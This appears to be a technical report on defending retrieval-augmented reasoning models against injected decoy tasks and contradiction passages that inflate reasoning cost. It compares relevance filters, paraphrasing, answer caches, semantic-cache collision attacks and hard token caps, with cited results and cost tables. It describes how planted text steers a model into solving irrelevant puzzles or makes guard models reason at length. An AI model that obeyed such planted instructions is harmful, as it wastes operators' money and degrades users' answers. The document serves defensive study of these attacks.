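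Context-aware decoys are harder to catch this way. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, the planted text opens with a plausible paragraph on why space agencies simulate Mars landings. It then presents the simulation's output as necessary for answering questions about such landings, and solving the decoy as a way to get that output without the simulator. The screening model should therefore also check whether a fact about the subject could depend on the decoy task. In this example it could not, because whether anyone has landed on Mars is a matter of record.

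This check does not use the user's question, so the application can run it once, when a document enters the collection, and reuse the result until the text changes. At GPT-6.2 Sol's price of $2 per million input tokens, reading a 7,900-token article costs about 1.6 cents, or less than 0.02 cents per request over a hundred requests. An application that searches the live web benefits less from reuse because it must check every new page while the user waits.

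Neither Kumar and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested a check of this kind, so an operator would have to measure its detection rate and its false-alarm rate, which matters just as much. If the check wrongly rejects 1% of clean passages and the application retrieves ten passages per question, almost 10% of clean requests would lose at least one passage. If one request in a thousand retrieves poisoned text, clean requests that lose a passage would outnumber poisoned requests by nearly a hundred to one. Losing one passage in ten does no harm for many questions, but an operator should test this before turning the check on.

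*I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) examines planted text that imitates a model's own reasoning to get past security rules. It recommends a related screen that treats any deliberation-style writing in documents and tool outputs as hostile. Deleting the special markers that enclose a model's reasoning is unreliable because these attacks also work without them. Models also differ in which texts affect them, so a defence that works on a development model can fail on the production model. An operator who changes the model should therefore test the defence again.

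A screen for deliberation-style writing might also catch some contradiction passages, because one of the styles Zhang and colleagues use to lengthen reasoning describes repeated rounds of logging, comparing and re-checking. However, an attacker can present the contradiction itself in plain prose.

### Extracting only what the question needs

The most thorough of these screens is a language model that receives the question and the retrieved text and returns only the parts needed to answer the question. It drops decoys as it would any other irrelevant text, so unlike a detector, it needs no definition of an attack.

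Kumar and colleagues used a short prompt to have GPT-4o filter the retrieved text. They told it to keep whatever directly answered the query, gave necessary background or supported a possible answer, and to remove anything unrelated, vague or misleading. They did not warn it that the text might itself contain instructions. They also asked for a "refined version" of the text, which left GPT-4o free to reword it.

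Safer instructions would mark where the retrieved text begins and ends, and tell the filter not to follow any request or solve any problem inside it. They would tell the filter to copy relevant sentences exactly, drop any sentence that sets the reader a task or makes the answer depend on one, and return an agreed empty result when nothing is relevant. The filter should not answer the question itself, because the reasoning model would then receive its guess as if it were a source. For questions that need inference, the instructions should ask for every clue for or against any possible answer. A model may still disregard these instructions, so they reduce the risk without removing it.

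The application can also number the sentences, have the filter return only the numbers of those worth keeping, and assemble the extract itself. The filter then cannot add or change any words, and its output shrinks to a few dozen tokens. This is less strict than limiting a reader model to fixed fields, because the attacker's sentences can still get through.

The filter reads the decoy, so the attack can work on it as well. A reasoning model used as the filter might solve the whole Sudoku before deciding that it is irrelevant. If GPT-6.2 Sol spent 7,000 reasoning tokens on that, the cost would be 7 cents, a quarter of the cost on GPT-6.2 Astra, and the user would still have to wait for them. GPT-4o, the filter in both experiments described below, produces no hidden reasoning. A non-reasoning model can still write a solution into its visible output, so the filter also needs a short output limit.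 At Sol's price, a 500-token limit caps the output cost at half a cent. An extract that reaches the limit is incomplete, and the application should treat that call as failed.

### Filtering on FreshQA and MuSR

In February 2025 the GPT-4o filter appeared to solve the problem. The table shows o1's average reasoning tokens on five FreshQA questions, before and after filtering, for four versions of the injected text. The last column compares the average after filtering with the 751 tokens o1 used on clean, unfiltered articles.

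| Injected text | Input tokens | Reasoning tokens | Relative to no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-aware | 11,282 → 196 | 1,711 → 589 | 0.8× |
| Context-agnostic | 8,237 → 191 | 7,313 → 576 | 0.8× |
| Context-aware, tuned | 11,320 → 162 | 5,850 → 346 | 0.5× |
| Context-agnostic, tuned | 11,191 → 231 | 13,555 → 640 | 0.9× |

Accuracy stayed at 100% throughout. An extract of about 190 tokens is too short to hold a 340-token decoy, so the filter must have removed most or all of it. Reasoning fell below the no-attack level, probably because o1 had far less text to process. Kumar and colleagues did not filter the clean articles, so they could not separate the effect of shorter text from that of removing the decoy. The perfect accuracy is also weak evidence, since o1 may have been able to answer without the articles.

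The revised paper repeats the experiment on MuSR, where prior knowledge doesn't help because the stories are fictional. The stories average 895 tokens, and the model has to infer the answer from clues scattered through the text. Without an attack, accuracy was 60%. When the filter processed stories with context-aware decoys, reasoning stayed near its normal level but accuracy fell to 30%. When it processed stories with context-agnostic decoys, reasoning was still six times the normal amount and accuracy was 0%.

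Judging by the 30%, the filter seems to have removed many of the clues along with the decoy. In a murder mystery, no sentence names the killer. A remark that one suspect was jealous of the victim, or owned a certain weapon, matters only when combined with others. A filter that looks for sentences "highly relevant" to the question could easily discard it. In a Wikipedia article, by contrast, one sentence often contains the whole answer.

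In the context-agnostic case, the filter probably kept the decoy and removed the story. The decoy begins with an instruction to solve the problem before answering anything, so a filter that selects material affecting the answer might classify it as essential. The score of 0% is worse than chance, since the murder mystery quoted in the paper has two suspects and a random guess would be right half the time. Without the story, the reasoning model may have declined to answer for lack of evidence or written about the decoy instead.

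Several oddities in the MuSR results make it difficult to draw firm conclusions. Under attack without the filter, accuracy rises from 60% to 100%, although an irrelevant puzzle should not help a model solve murder mysteries. The paper gives no figure for context-aware decoys without the filter, so it is unknown how much extra reasoning the filter prevented. The paper's text gives the reduced accuracy as 40%, but the table gives 30%. The table also does not name the target model. All its accuracies are multiples of ten, which would fit a sample of only ten questions. If there were ten, three correct answers would be compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and the drop from 60% could be chance. Zero correct answers out of ten would be much harder to attribute to chance.

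The two experiments do not strictly contradict each other, because they differ in the kind of question, the length of the sources and perhaps the target model. A filter is a reasonable choice for an application that looks up single facts in long documents. The MuSR results justify leaving the filter off in an application that draws conclusions from scattered evidence, until a test on the application's own questions shows that accuracy holds. GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one might keep more of the clues.

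### Filtering contradiction passages

A relevance filter would keep a contradiction passage. Zhang and colleagues instead tested a filter that checks whether a passage is trustworthy, modelled on TrustRAG. TrustRAG, a 2025 defence, groups the retrieved passages by similarity and drops those that seem to conflict with the other passages or with the model's existing knowledge. The table shows the results on HotpotQA. The accuracy column lists figures for clean text, poisoned text, and poisoned text after filtering.

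| Model | Amplification, unfiltered → filtered | Added reasoning removed | Accuracy: clean, poisoned, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.8× → 5.3× | 78% | 50%, 75%, 64% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6.9× → 4.0× | 50% | 57%, 72%, 71% |
| Qwen-Plus | 24.7× → 4.0× | 88% | 54%, 78%, 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.4× → 8.4× | 21% | 50%, 62%, 52% |
| GPT-5.1 | 7.6× → 4.1× | 53% | 72%, 81%, 75% |

The filter helped on every model, but by very different amounts. On Gemini it removed only about a fifth of the added reasoning. Qwen-Plus improved the most but still used about 8,900 reasoning tokens per question, more than DeepSeek-R1 used without the filter. Zhang and colleagues write that most of the poisoned passages got past the filter. That is hard to reconcile with an 88% reduction on Qwen-Plus, unless the filter happened to catch the passages that caused the longest reasoning, or shortened the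 reasoning by also removing other text.

On all five models, filtering lowered accuracy compared with the unfiltered attack, by up to eleven percentage points, but never below the accuracy on clean text. The poisoned passages apparently contained the correct figure, so removing them removed that figure too. An operator who compared only the two poisoned conditions would wrongly conclude that the filter damaged the answers.

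The tests in *DenialRAG* help explain why trust-based filters miss so much. They concern planted wrong answers, but the attacker is likewise limited to one short passage per question. Each passage names the correct answer, calls it a common misconception and gives a reason why older sources got it wrong. On HotpotQA with GPT-4o-mini, TrustRAG reduced the attack's success rate only from 87% to 62%. Four other single-passage attacks also succeeded against TrustRAG at least 60% of the time. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that looking for conflicts may not be enough when a passage explains the conflict away. Contradiction passages similarly attribute their different figures to different counting rules. Grouping by similarity also helps little against a single passage, since it works best when an attacker plants several near-copies.

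The published contradiction passages state how many of their own claims are true. Honest sources seldom do this, so a screening model could look for such statements with little extra computation. This check would catch text copied from the paper, but an attacker who knew about it could express the same constraint in another way.

### What a filter costs

A filter adds the cost of a second model to every request, but it also reduces the amount of text that the expensive model reads. In early 2025, GPT-4o cost $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and o1 cost $15 and $60. The table applies these prices to the token counts from the five FreshQA questions. It also applies the current prices of GPT-6.2 Sol as the filter and GPT-6.2 Astra as the main model to the same counts. The poisoned case uses the untuned context-agnostic decoy. The figures for clean text with a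 filter are estimates that assume a 200-token extract and no change in o1's reasoning.

| Cost per request | GPT-4o and o1, early 2025 | Sol and Astra, now |
|---|---|---|
| Clean text, no filter | 17.0 cents | 9.7 cents |
| Clean text, filter | 7.6 cents | 5.4 cents |
| Poisoned text, no filter | 56.7 cents | 36.2 cents |
| Poisoned text, filter | 6.6 cents | 4.7 cents |

At 2025 prices, the filter cost about 2.2 cents per clean request and saved 11.5 cents of o1's input, so it would have more than halved the cost even if no one had attacked the application. At current prices, it still saves 4.4 cents per clean request. The calculation assumes that Sol produces no reasoning tokens and leaves out the filter's instructions, which add a few hundredths of a cent.

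The saving depends on how much text the filter keeps. Let N be the number of retrieved tokens and k the number kept. If the main model's input price is a, and the filter's input and output prices are b and c, the filter changes the cost of a clean request by

bN + ck − a(N − k).

The first two terms are the cost of running the filter, and the last is the saving on the main model's input. The filter saves money overall when k/N is less than (a − b)/(a + c). For Sol and Astra, that limit is (8 − 2)/(8 + 10), or one third. At the 2025 prices it was one half. If the filter returns sentence numbers instead of text, the output cost almost disappears and the limit rises to three quarters.

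If Astra's input is cached but the filter's is not, the filter adds about 1.6 cents to a clean request instead of saving 4.4, because Astra's cached input costs less than Sol's ordinary input. The filter also has little to save on short sources. On SQuAD passages, it would add roughly a tenth of a cent per request. Since a poisoned request costs an extra 29 cents, a filter that stopped every decoy would still break even once about one request in 300 retrieved poisoned text.

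These sums exclude the cost of wrong answers, which can easily outweigh the rest. If a wrong answer costs the operator a dollar in support time or lost business, a filter that saves 4.4 cents per request loses money once it causes more than about four wrong answers per hundred requests. The drop in accuracy on MuSR, if it is real, was equivalent to thirty per hundred.

The filter also delays every answer, because the reasoning model cannot start until the extract is ready. Models read much faster than they write, so most of the delay comes from writing the extract. At 100 tokens a second, a 200-token extract takes two seconds, and a list of sentence numbers takes a fraction of that. The reasoning model makes up some of this time because it has less to read. At the same speed, 7,000 unnecessary reasoning tokens would take 70 seconds. If the application screens several documents at once, the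 delay is only as long as the slowest call.

### Attacks on the filter

An attacker who knows about the filter can write text to get past it, most simply by claiming relevance, for example by stating that the decoy's result is essential to any answer on the subject, as the Mars text does. An attacker can also target the filter itself with a denial-of-service attack. *From Shield to Target* describes attacks that make language-model guards reason at length about the text they are supposed to inspect. The planted text is fluent and has no fixed vocabulary, so perplexity filters and lists of banned words do not catch it. Guards with stronger reasoning were stuck for longer because they followed the planted text's structure more readily. This is another reason to use a filter that does not reason.

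Limiting the filter's output or running time caps the computation each call can use, but the application then needs a rule for calls that do not finish. If it passes the unscreened text to the model, an attacker can get the decoy through by making the filter reach its limit. Blocking the whole request instead lets the attacker deny service to anyone whose question retrieves the poisoned page.

Screening each source in a separate call avoids this choice. When a call fails, the application drops that source and answers from the rest, so an attacker who plants a page that makes the filter fail removes only that page. Separate calls also prevent text in one document from influencing what the filter keeps from another. Each call has to repeat the instructions, which costs about 0.04 cents per source for 200 tokens on Sol. The filter also loses some context when a sentence in one document makes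 sense only alongside another. If the poisoned page is the only source of a needed fact, dropping it leaves the user without an answer, and the application should tell the user that a source was unavailable instead of letting the model guess.

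## Rewriting retrieved text and reusing answers

In paraphrasing, a second model restates each retrieved document, and the reasoning model reads only the restatement. This should break attacks that depend on exact wording, such as a string of odd characters that a search program has tuned to disrupt a particular model. Paraphrasing should also preserve the facts in each document, so it looks safer than relevance filtering, which deletes text, for questions that depend on many small clues.

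However, a decoy task does not depend on exact wording. "Solve this Sudoku before answering" and "work through the puzzle below first, then reply" require the same work. Kumar and colleagues tested paraphrasing by instructing a model to preserve the core meaning, retain all important information and leave the purpose of the text unchanged. A model that follows those instructions well will restate the decoy too, including the puzzle grid.

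### Two experiments with opposite results

The table shows reasoning after paraphrasing, relative to reasoning on clean, unparaphrased text. The 2025 experiment used o1 and five FreshQA questions, and the 2026 experiment used MuSR stories.

| Injected text | FreshQA, reasoning | FreshQA, accuracy | MuSR, reasoning | MuSR, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, no paraphrase | 1× | 100% | 1× | 60% |
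| Context-agnostic | 9.9× | 100% | 0.5× | 50% |
| Context-agnostic, tuned | 11.5× | 100% | – | – |
| Context-aware | 0.7× | 100% | 1.5× | 40% |
| Context-aware, tuned | 0.6× | 100% | – | – |

On FreshQA, paraphrasing did not reduce the 9.7-fold increase in reasoning caused by the untuned context-agnostic decoy. With paraphrasing, the tuned version's increase fell from 18.1× to 11.5×, but results varied so much between the five questions that the true average could be anywhere from about 1,300 to 15,900 tokens. Paraphrasing stopped both context-aware decoys, including the tuned one, which had caused a 7.8× increase. On MuSR with paraphrasing, the context-agnostic decoy had no visible effect on reasoning, but the context-aware one still caused some extra reasoning.

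Kumar and colleagues published the same paraphrasing prompt both times, so the prompt can't explain the reversal. The length of the sources may explain part of it. On FreshQA, GPT-4o reduced inputs of 8,000–11,000 tokens to 1,000–1,400, so it was summarizing them. A summary would probably keep an order to solve a problem before answering, but drop a calculation buried in a passage about landing simulations because it looks like a detail. MuSR stories are much shorter, so there is less reason to cut and a context-aware decoy is more likely to survive.

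That does not explain why the context-agnostic decoy stopped working on MuSR, but the wording of the attack may be part of the reason. In the revised paper, Kumar and colleagues compare several versions of the instructions around the decoy. The model treated one version as suspicious. Another required so many calculations that the model skipped them and proceeded as if the results agreed, and a third got it to do all the work. If models are this sensitive to phrasing, a paraphrase could turn an effective decoy into one that the model skips.

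The target model may also have changed, and any defence would look effective on a model that ignores such decoys. But in the same set of experiments, context-agnostic decoys still caused six times the normal amount of reasoning after filtering, so the model did not ignore them, assuming the same model was used throughout.

The drop to half the normal reasoning may be a bad sign. Together with accuracy of 50%, no better than guessing, it suggests that the paraphrase removed part of the story along with the decoy. The evidence for lost accuracy is thin, though, because the MuSR defence tests may have had only ten questions, compared with the roughly fifty samples Kumar and colleagues used to compare types of attack. In that case, the falls to 50% and 40% amount to one and two answers. Even with fifty questions, the fall to 40% would be of borderline statistical significance.

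I don't expect either pattern to carry over to another application, and an operator should not count on paraphrasing alone. To find out whether it helps, the operator can paraphrase a hundred poisoned documents and count how many results still contain a solvable puzzle. This costs a few dollars and doesn't involve the reasoning model. Paraphrasing the same documents without the decoys will show whether the facts survive.

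After paraphrasing, contextual correctness on FreshQA fell to 80% for the context-agnostic decoy and 90% for its tuned version, so traces of the decoy appeared in some answers. The paraphrase may have blurred the injected instruction to hide the puzzle's result in a single harmless word. This side effect may help defenders, because users are more likely to report an answer that mentions a strange calculation.

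### Attacks that rely on meaning

Contradiction passages should be harder to disrupt by paraphrasing, because the conflict lies in the claims and figures, which a faithful paraphrase preserves. Zhang and colleagues tested limits written into the prompt and filters on retrieved passages, but not paraphrasing.

The closest evidence comes from *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026), a study of planted wrong answers. Its attack presents a false claim as an authoritative correction. On two question sets, 63% to 77% of the attacks still worked after a model paraphrased the passages, because the rewritten text still read like a correction. Of the older attacks tested, rewriting weakened plain prompt injection the most. That fits the MuSR result better than the FreshQA one, although the attacks in this study aim to cause wrong answers rather than long reasoning.

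"Paraphrase" can also mean rewriting the user's question before retrieval, as in the defence of that name tested by Zhurekbay and colleagues. The question is reworded so that it shares fewer words with the poisoned passage. This may keep a page from being selected, but it doesn't change the page's text.

### Storing answers

If an application stores its answers, a poisoned page can't inflate the model's reasoning twice for the same question. In exact-match caching, the application computes a fingerprint of the question, a short code that changes if any character changes, and looks it up in a table. If the fingerprint is there, the application returns the stored answer without calling the model. Otherwise it retrieves documents, runs the model and stores the new answer.

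Semantic caching also matches questions that mean the same thing in different words. *LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cache that scores how similar a new question is to stored ones, much as retrieval software does. If a stored question is close enough, the cache returns its answer to the user.

Both methods avoid all the reasoning on a match, but the first request still costs the full amount. Suppose users' questions retrieve a poisoned article 1,000 times, and each request costs an extra 27 cents, as in the FreshQA example at GPT-6.2 Astra's prices. Without a cache, the attack costs $270. If the requests consist of 50 questions repeated word for word, either cache reduces this to $13.50. If users ask those 50 questions in their own words, only a semantic cache helps much. Neither cache helps much if they ask 1,000 different questions about the article.

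Kumar and colleagues proposed both kinds of caching in the first version of their paper but did not measure them, and they left caching out of the revised defences. Their semantic caching was unusual because it would find a similar harmless request and give that to the model instead of the new one. The model would still have to run, so this would save the decoy's tokens but not the computation needed for an ordinary answer.

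Stored answers go out of date. An expiry time limits how old they can get, but the application pays for the decoy again after each expiry. If the answer to a popular question expires every hour, one poisoned page can add 24 × 27 cents, or about $6.50, a day. The operator can instead include fingerprints of the retrieved documents in the lookup, so that an edit to a document forces a new answer. However, an attacker with editing rights can then force a new answer every few minutes by changing a comma.

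Prompt caching, which lets providers discount repeated input, stores the processed form of text the model has already read. Unlike reusing answers, it reduces only the work of processing input, and the model still has to generate its reasoning again.

Operators who run their own models can also process each retrieved chunk separately and reuse the result wherever the chunk appears. *Fast to Start, Slow to Finish* (2026) found that this can lengthen reasoning even without an attack. At points where the model's normal reasoning began a new sentence or line, reusing chunks multiplied the probability that the next word would be "Wait" by 1.7 to 6.4. Variants of the method that raised this probability more also led the model to write "Wait" more often, as it went back to check what it had read. An operator who adopts this method to cut the cost of reading retrieved text should therefore check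 whether the cost of reasoning rises.

### Wrong matches and planted answers

A semantic cache can return the wrong answer when a new question is close in meaning to a stored one but has a different answer, as with "When did a human first land on the Moon?" and "When did a human first land on Mars?" A strict similarity threshold reduces these errors but misses more genuine rewordings. Liang and colleagues found a clear gap in similarity between 500 pairs of reworded questions and 500 random pairs, but random pairs are an easy test because most concern unrelated subjects. An operator should set the threshold using pairs of similar questions with different answers.

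Attackers can also cause wrong matches. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) describes an attack on caches that several customers share. The attacker adds a chosen ending to a question so that the cache matches it to a different question that a victim is likely to ask. When the victim asks that question, the cache returns the answer to the attacker's question.

In tests by Liang and colleagues, such attacks matched the victim's question 79% to 97% of the time, once the attacker had made the model produce the planted answer. Their defence, LaCache, uses a small model to generate the first 20 tokens of a fresh answer and compares them with the start of the stored answer. This reduced the match rate to between 0% and 4% in most tests and to 14% for the hardest attack. The cache still recognised about 85% to 93% of legitimate rewordings and kept 73% to 97% of its savings in computation.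 An attack that gave a correct answer before adding the harmful part still succeeded in 17% of attempts.

Applying this check to a reasoning model takes care because the model's visible answer begins only after it has finished reasoning. Generating those 20 tokens could therefore trigger the long reasoning that the cache is meant to avoid. A small model that does not reason would avoid this, but it would need the retrieved documents to answer questions about them.

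Exact-match caching with a cryptographic fingerprint avoids these deliberate collisions, since an attacker has no practical way to give two different questions the same fingerprint. Separate semantic caches for each customer keep one customer from planting answers for another, but they produce fewer matches. They also help with privacy, because a fast response from a shared cache can reveal that someone else has asked a similar question.

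### Keeping a record of known attacks

Liu and colleagues suggest storing prompts known to cause very long reasoning. A service could compare each new prompt with them and, on a match, reuse the stored processing or return a prepared answer. Reusing the processing saves only the work of reading the prompt, as with prompt caching. A prepared answer also saves the reasoning, but it suits puzzles that an attacker types in directly. In a retrieval-augmented application, the answer has to fit the user's question, so dropping the matching passage is more useful.

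The comparison should use chunks rather than whole pages, because a decoy makes up only about 4% of a typical poisoned FreshQA article and would barely change the page's score. This could work well against context-agnostic injections, since an attacker may paste the same template into hundreds of pages. The first copy still gets through, and someone has to identify it as the cause of the long reasoning.

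Attackers can evade the record by varying their text. When Liu and colleagues trained their attack model without a reward for variety, its puzzles had an average similarity of 0.99, where 1 means identical. With the reward, the average fell to 0.54. A similarity threshold low enough to link these more varied puzzles might also catch legitimate pages about mathematics.

### Treating a document once or at every request

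An application can paraphrase or check a document when adding it to the index (the searchable collection) or each time a question retrieves it. The table shows the cost for a 7,900-token article over 1,000 retrievals, with GPT-6.2 Sol as the paraphrasing model and Astra as the main model. The short paraphrase is 1,200 tokens, about the length GPT-4o produced on FreshQA, and the full paraphrase is as long as the original.

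| Treatment | Paraphrasing | Astra's reading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $63.20 | $63.20 |
| Short, at every request | $27.80 | $9.60 | $37.40 |
| Short, once | $0.03 | $9.60 | $9.63 |
| Full, at every request | $94.80 | $63.20 | $158.00 |
| Full, once | $0.09 | $63.20 | $63.29 |

Delay is another reason to paraphrase in advance. At 100 tokens a second, writing a full paraphrase takes 79 seconds, longer than the delay a 7,000-token decoy causes. Paraphrasing parts of the article in parallel would shorten the wait but cost the same. A stored paraphrase also stays identical across requests, which makes it eligible for prompt-caching discounts.

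At these prices, an operator can afford to treat documents more carefully. Having Astra write the full paraphrase would cost about 38 cents, or 0.04 cents per retrieval, and a person could review the documents that users retrieve most. But if the paraphrase omits a fact, that fact will be missing from all 1,000 requests, so the operator should keep the original and be able to restore it.

An application that processes documents in advance has to do so without the user's question. It can paraphrase them, search for known attacks and check for tasks that don't belong in a document, but it can't filter the text down to what one question needs. Short paraphrases are also risky, because they may leave out details that someone asks about later.

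Short paraphrases of a million articles would cost about $28,000, but large collections contain many documents that nobody ever retrieves. The operator can save most of this money by paraphrasing each document when it is first retrieved and storing the result with a fingerprint of the original, so that the application repeats the work only when the text changes. The first user to retrieve a document waits longer.

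On the live web, an application can't treat pages in advance because it doesn't know which ones a search will return. Even a page it has already checked may have changed since, and a website can show clean text to one visitor and poisoned text to the next. So the application has to treat the copy it has just downloaded, while the user waits. It could instead answer from stored copies of frequently used sites, but it would miss anything published since the last update.

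## Hard caps on reasoning tokens

A hard cap is a token limit that the software running the model enforces by stopping generation, whatever the model is doing. It still works when injected text reaches the model, whereas screening and rewriting help only if they remove the text first. Because the software only counts tokens, the cap also covers attacks nobody has thought of yet.

A cap guarantees a maximum price per call. If C is the cap on output tokens, one call costs at most

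(input price × input tokens + output price × C) / 1,000,000.

On GPT-6.2 Astra, a cap of 2,000 reasoning tokens limits the cost of a poisoned FreshQA request with 7,603 input tokens to 14.1 cents, compared with 34.9 cents in the uncapped example. The cap doesn't guarantee that the user gets an answer.

A per-call cap also doesn't limit the total across calls. A coding agent may make dozens of calls in one job, each with a fresh allowance, so a job or session needs its own limit. Wasted reasoning can also be billed again later in a conversation, because on Claude models numbered 4.6 and higher, Anthropic keeps the reasoning from earlier turns and charges for it as input. At Fable 5.2's input price, 7,000 wasted tokens would add as much as 5.6 cents to every later turn. A 2,000-token cap would reduce that to at most 1.6 cents.

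### What happens at the limit

When a call reaches the limit, the model stops, even in the middle of a sentence. OpenAI still charges for the input and all the reasoning, even if the response contains no visible text.

A model can use up its token limit before it answers, even without an attacker. In the Google developer forum thread *Regression bug in 2.5 family*, a developer gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a one-sentence request and a limit of 100 output tokens. The model generated 99 tokens and returned an empty reply. In another thread, *Thinking ate all the tokens and hit MAX_TOKENS*, the same model generated 65,535 reasoning tokens and no answer.

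If the model reaches the cap partway through its answer, the application may receive only part of it. The application should treat a partial answer as a failed call, because the missing part may contain an important qualification. A developer reports in *GPT-5 on "minimal"* that OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface returned nothing when it cut an answer off at 400 tokens, and counted all 400 as reasoning. If that is right, cut-off calls make reasoning look longer than it was, so logs should mark these calls separately.

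Some applications do not log these calls at all. *128k output tokens spike on narrative generation calls on gpt-5.2* reports that about 256,000 billed tokens were missing from an application's database, although each call had a 300-token limit. The application retried failed calls up to three times, and its code raised an error before saving their token counts. If the limit held, using that many tokens would have taken more than 850 failed calls, so the retries may not fully explain the missing tokens. Saving the usage record before checking whether the response is complete would at least show which calls used the tokens.

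### Closing the reasoning and forcing an answer

Budget forcing ends the reasoning but lets the model continue to an answer. Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *s1*, using a 32-billion-parameter model they had trained on 1,000 worked examples. When the reasoning reaches its limit, the software inserts the marker that normally ends it, and the model answers from whatever it has worked out so far. The method can also lengthen reasoning by blocking the end marker and adding the word "Wait", which often makes the model check its work.

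Muennighoff and colleagues found that accuracy on competition mathematics and doctoral-level science questions fell as they tightened the limit. Lengthening the reasoning raised accuracy on a 2024 mathematics contest from 50% to 57%, which is only two more of its 30 problems but fits the general pattern that extra reasoning helps on hard questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *When Reasoning Goes Astray* that fixed budgets can discard useful work because they do not separate normal reasoning from runaway reasoning. They also note that models may keep producing redundant solutions after finding the right answer, and a cut at that stage loses nothing.

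Under attack, a hard cap is likely to cut reasoning off too early. After 2,000 tokens, a model that works on the decoy first may not have started on the user's question, so a forced answer would involve almost no reasoning about it. That may be enough for looking up a fact, which Google lists among the tasks that do not require thinking, but it will probably work much less well for the murder mysteries in MuSR. Kumar and colleagues did not test forced answers as a defence, so operators need to measure the loss in answer quality themselves.

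Budget forcing requires control of the software that generates the tokens, so it suits operators who run open models themselves. vLLM's *Reasoning Outputs* describes how to use it in vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. The operator sets a `thinking_token_budget`, and when the reasoning reaches that limit, the software forces the model to produce the end marker. To make the change less abrupt, the operator can put a phrase before the marker, such as "I have to give the solution based on the reasoning directly now".

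If the model then opens another block of reasoning, vLLM's code closes it immediately. However, the model can continue reasoning in its visible answer. According to Google Cloud's documentation as of August 2026, reasoning-style text may appear in a Gemini model's output even with thinking turned off. The operator therefore also needs a limit on total output.

### Enforced limits and targets

Several settings that look like caps only guide the model. Anthropic's `budget_tokens`, for example, sets a target for reasoning on the older Claude models that accept it, and Claude 4.7 and later models reject requests that use it. On the older models, `max_tokens` is the hard limit on reasoning and answer together, and AWS's *Adaptive thinking* describes it the same way for Claude Sonnet 5.

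Google offers a `thinkingBudget` for the Gemini 2.5 models, but warns that the model may exceed it, and Google Cloud's documentation calls it a soft limit. Gemini 3 and later models use a `thinkingLevel` instead. Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3*, from late 2025, describes these levels as relative guidelines, not token guarantees. In the forum thread *thinkingLevel*, a developer reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash used about 64,000 reasoning tokens on a simple prompt at the "low" level, and that Google billed for them even though the model returned no answer. Google hasn't confirmed the report, but it is consistent with the setting being only a guideline.

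The table gives the limits and the date of each provider's documentation.

| Provider and date | Enforced limit | What it counts | Targets only | Sign of a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 22, 2026 | `max_output_tokens` | Reasoning, answer and hidden formatting | Effort setting | Status `incomplete`, reason `max_output_tokens` |
| Anthropic, November 14, 2026 | `max_tokens` | Reasoning and answer | `budget_tokens`, effort setting | Stop reason `max_tokens` |
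| Google, September 6, 2026 | `maxOutputTokens` | Reasoning and answer | `thinkingBudget`, `thinkingLevel` | Finish reason `MAX_TOKENS` |
| vLLM, June 4, 2026 | `thinking_token_budget` | Reasoning only | – | No separate signal documented |
| vLLM, June 4, 2026 | `max_tokens` | Reasoning and answer | – | Finish reason `length` |

Some entries rest on weaker evidence than the providers' documentation. The entry for Claude's stop reason comes from an unofficial guide by AllThings.How. The entries for Gemini's limit and finish reason come from the API response in the thread about the 100-token request. Google also advises that limiting thinking leaves more output tokens for the response, which suggests that thinking and the response share a limit. The `length` signal comes from OpenAI's Chat Completions format, which vLLM copies.

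When vLLM forces reasoning to end at the budget, the response may look like any other finished response. The operator can count these cases by comparing the number of reasoning tokens in each response with the budget.

A limit on reasoning tokens alone may not stop attacks on coding agents. With a poisoned skill file, Codex averaged 795 reasoning tokens and more than 9,000 other output tokens per job, so a cap of 1,000 reasoning tokens would seldom have taken effect. A cap on total output covers both kinds of tokens, provided that the agent does not spread them over many calls.

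Software faults can also disable a limit without warning. According to a reply in *thinking_token_budget silently ignored when passed via extra_args in vLLM 0.18.0*, that version does not support the budget and ignores it when a developer passes it as an extra argument. Neoteric's *your vllm thinking budget was doing nothing with mtp on* reports that before version 0.21.0, released on May 15, 2026, the budget had no effect with speculative decoding, which drafts several tokens ahead to save time. vLLM's code also drops the budget if the operator's configuration has no end marker. Operators can test the limit after every upgrade by sending a long puzzle with a budget of 50 tokens and checking the token count in the response.

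The difference between caps and targets matters more for security than for ordinary cost control. In their survey of resource consumption threats, Zhang and colleagues found that most methods of limiting reasoning aim to improve efficiency in normal use. A setting that lowers average reasoning tokens by a third is useful for that even if the model ignores it on one request in a thousand, but an attacker will look for text that makes the model ignore it every time.

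### Choosing the cap

A lower cap limits an attack more tightly but also stops more ordinary requests. The lognormal fit to o1's clean FreshQA reasoning, which has a mean of 565 tokens, gives an estimate of this trade-off. The share of clean requests that need more than C reasoning tokens is

1 − Φ((ln C − 6.00) / 0.825),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a cap of 2,000, ln C is 7.60, which is 1.94 standard deviations above the mean of the logarithms. About 2.6% of a normal distribution lies beyond that point. Dividing the cap by 565 gives the highest possible average amplification. The costs in the table are for GPT-6.2 Astra.

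| Cap on reasoning | Clean requests cut off | Maximum amplification | Maximum cost of a poisoned request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13% | 1.8× | 10.1 cents |
| 2,000 | 2.6% | 3.5× | 14.1 cents |
| 4,000 | 0.3% | 7.1× | 22.1 cents |
| None | 0% | 12.6× (measured) | 34.9 cents (measured average) |

In this example, 2,000 is a reasonable starting point. Lowering the cap to 1,000 would save another 4 cents per poisoned request but cut off five times as many clean ones. The percentages depend on the fitted curve, so an operator with enough logged requests should count how many exceed each cap.

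The limits on amplification are averages over all questions. A question that normally takes 100 reasoning tokens can still grow to 2,000, or 20×.

A limit that covers both the reasoning and the answer must also leave room for the answer. o1's visible answers on FreshQA averaged about 70 tokens, so an operator might set the total at 2,200. Poisoned reasoning can use the extra tokens too, which raises the maximum amplification from 3.5× to 3.9×.

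OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when developers start experimenting with its models. That helps them learn how many tokens their requests need, but it offers little protection in production. On Astra, 25,000 output tokens cost a dollar, and in this example that is 44 times the average number of reasoning tokens used without injected text.

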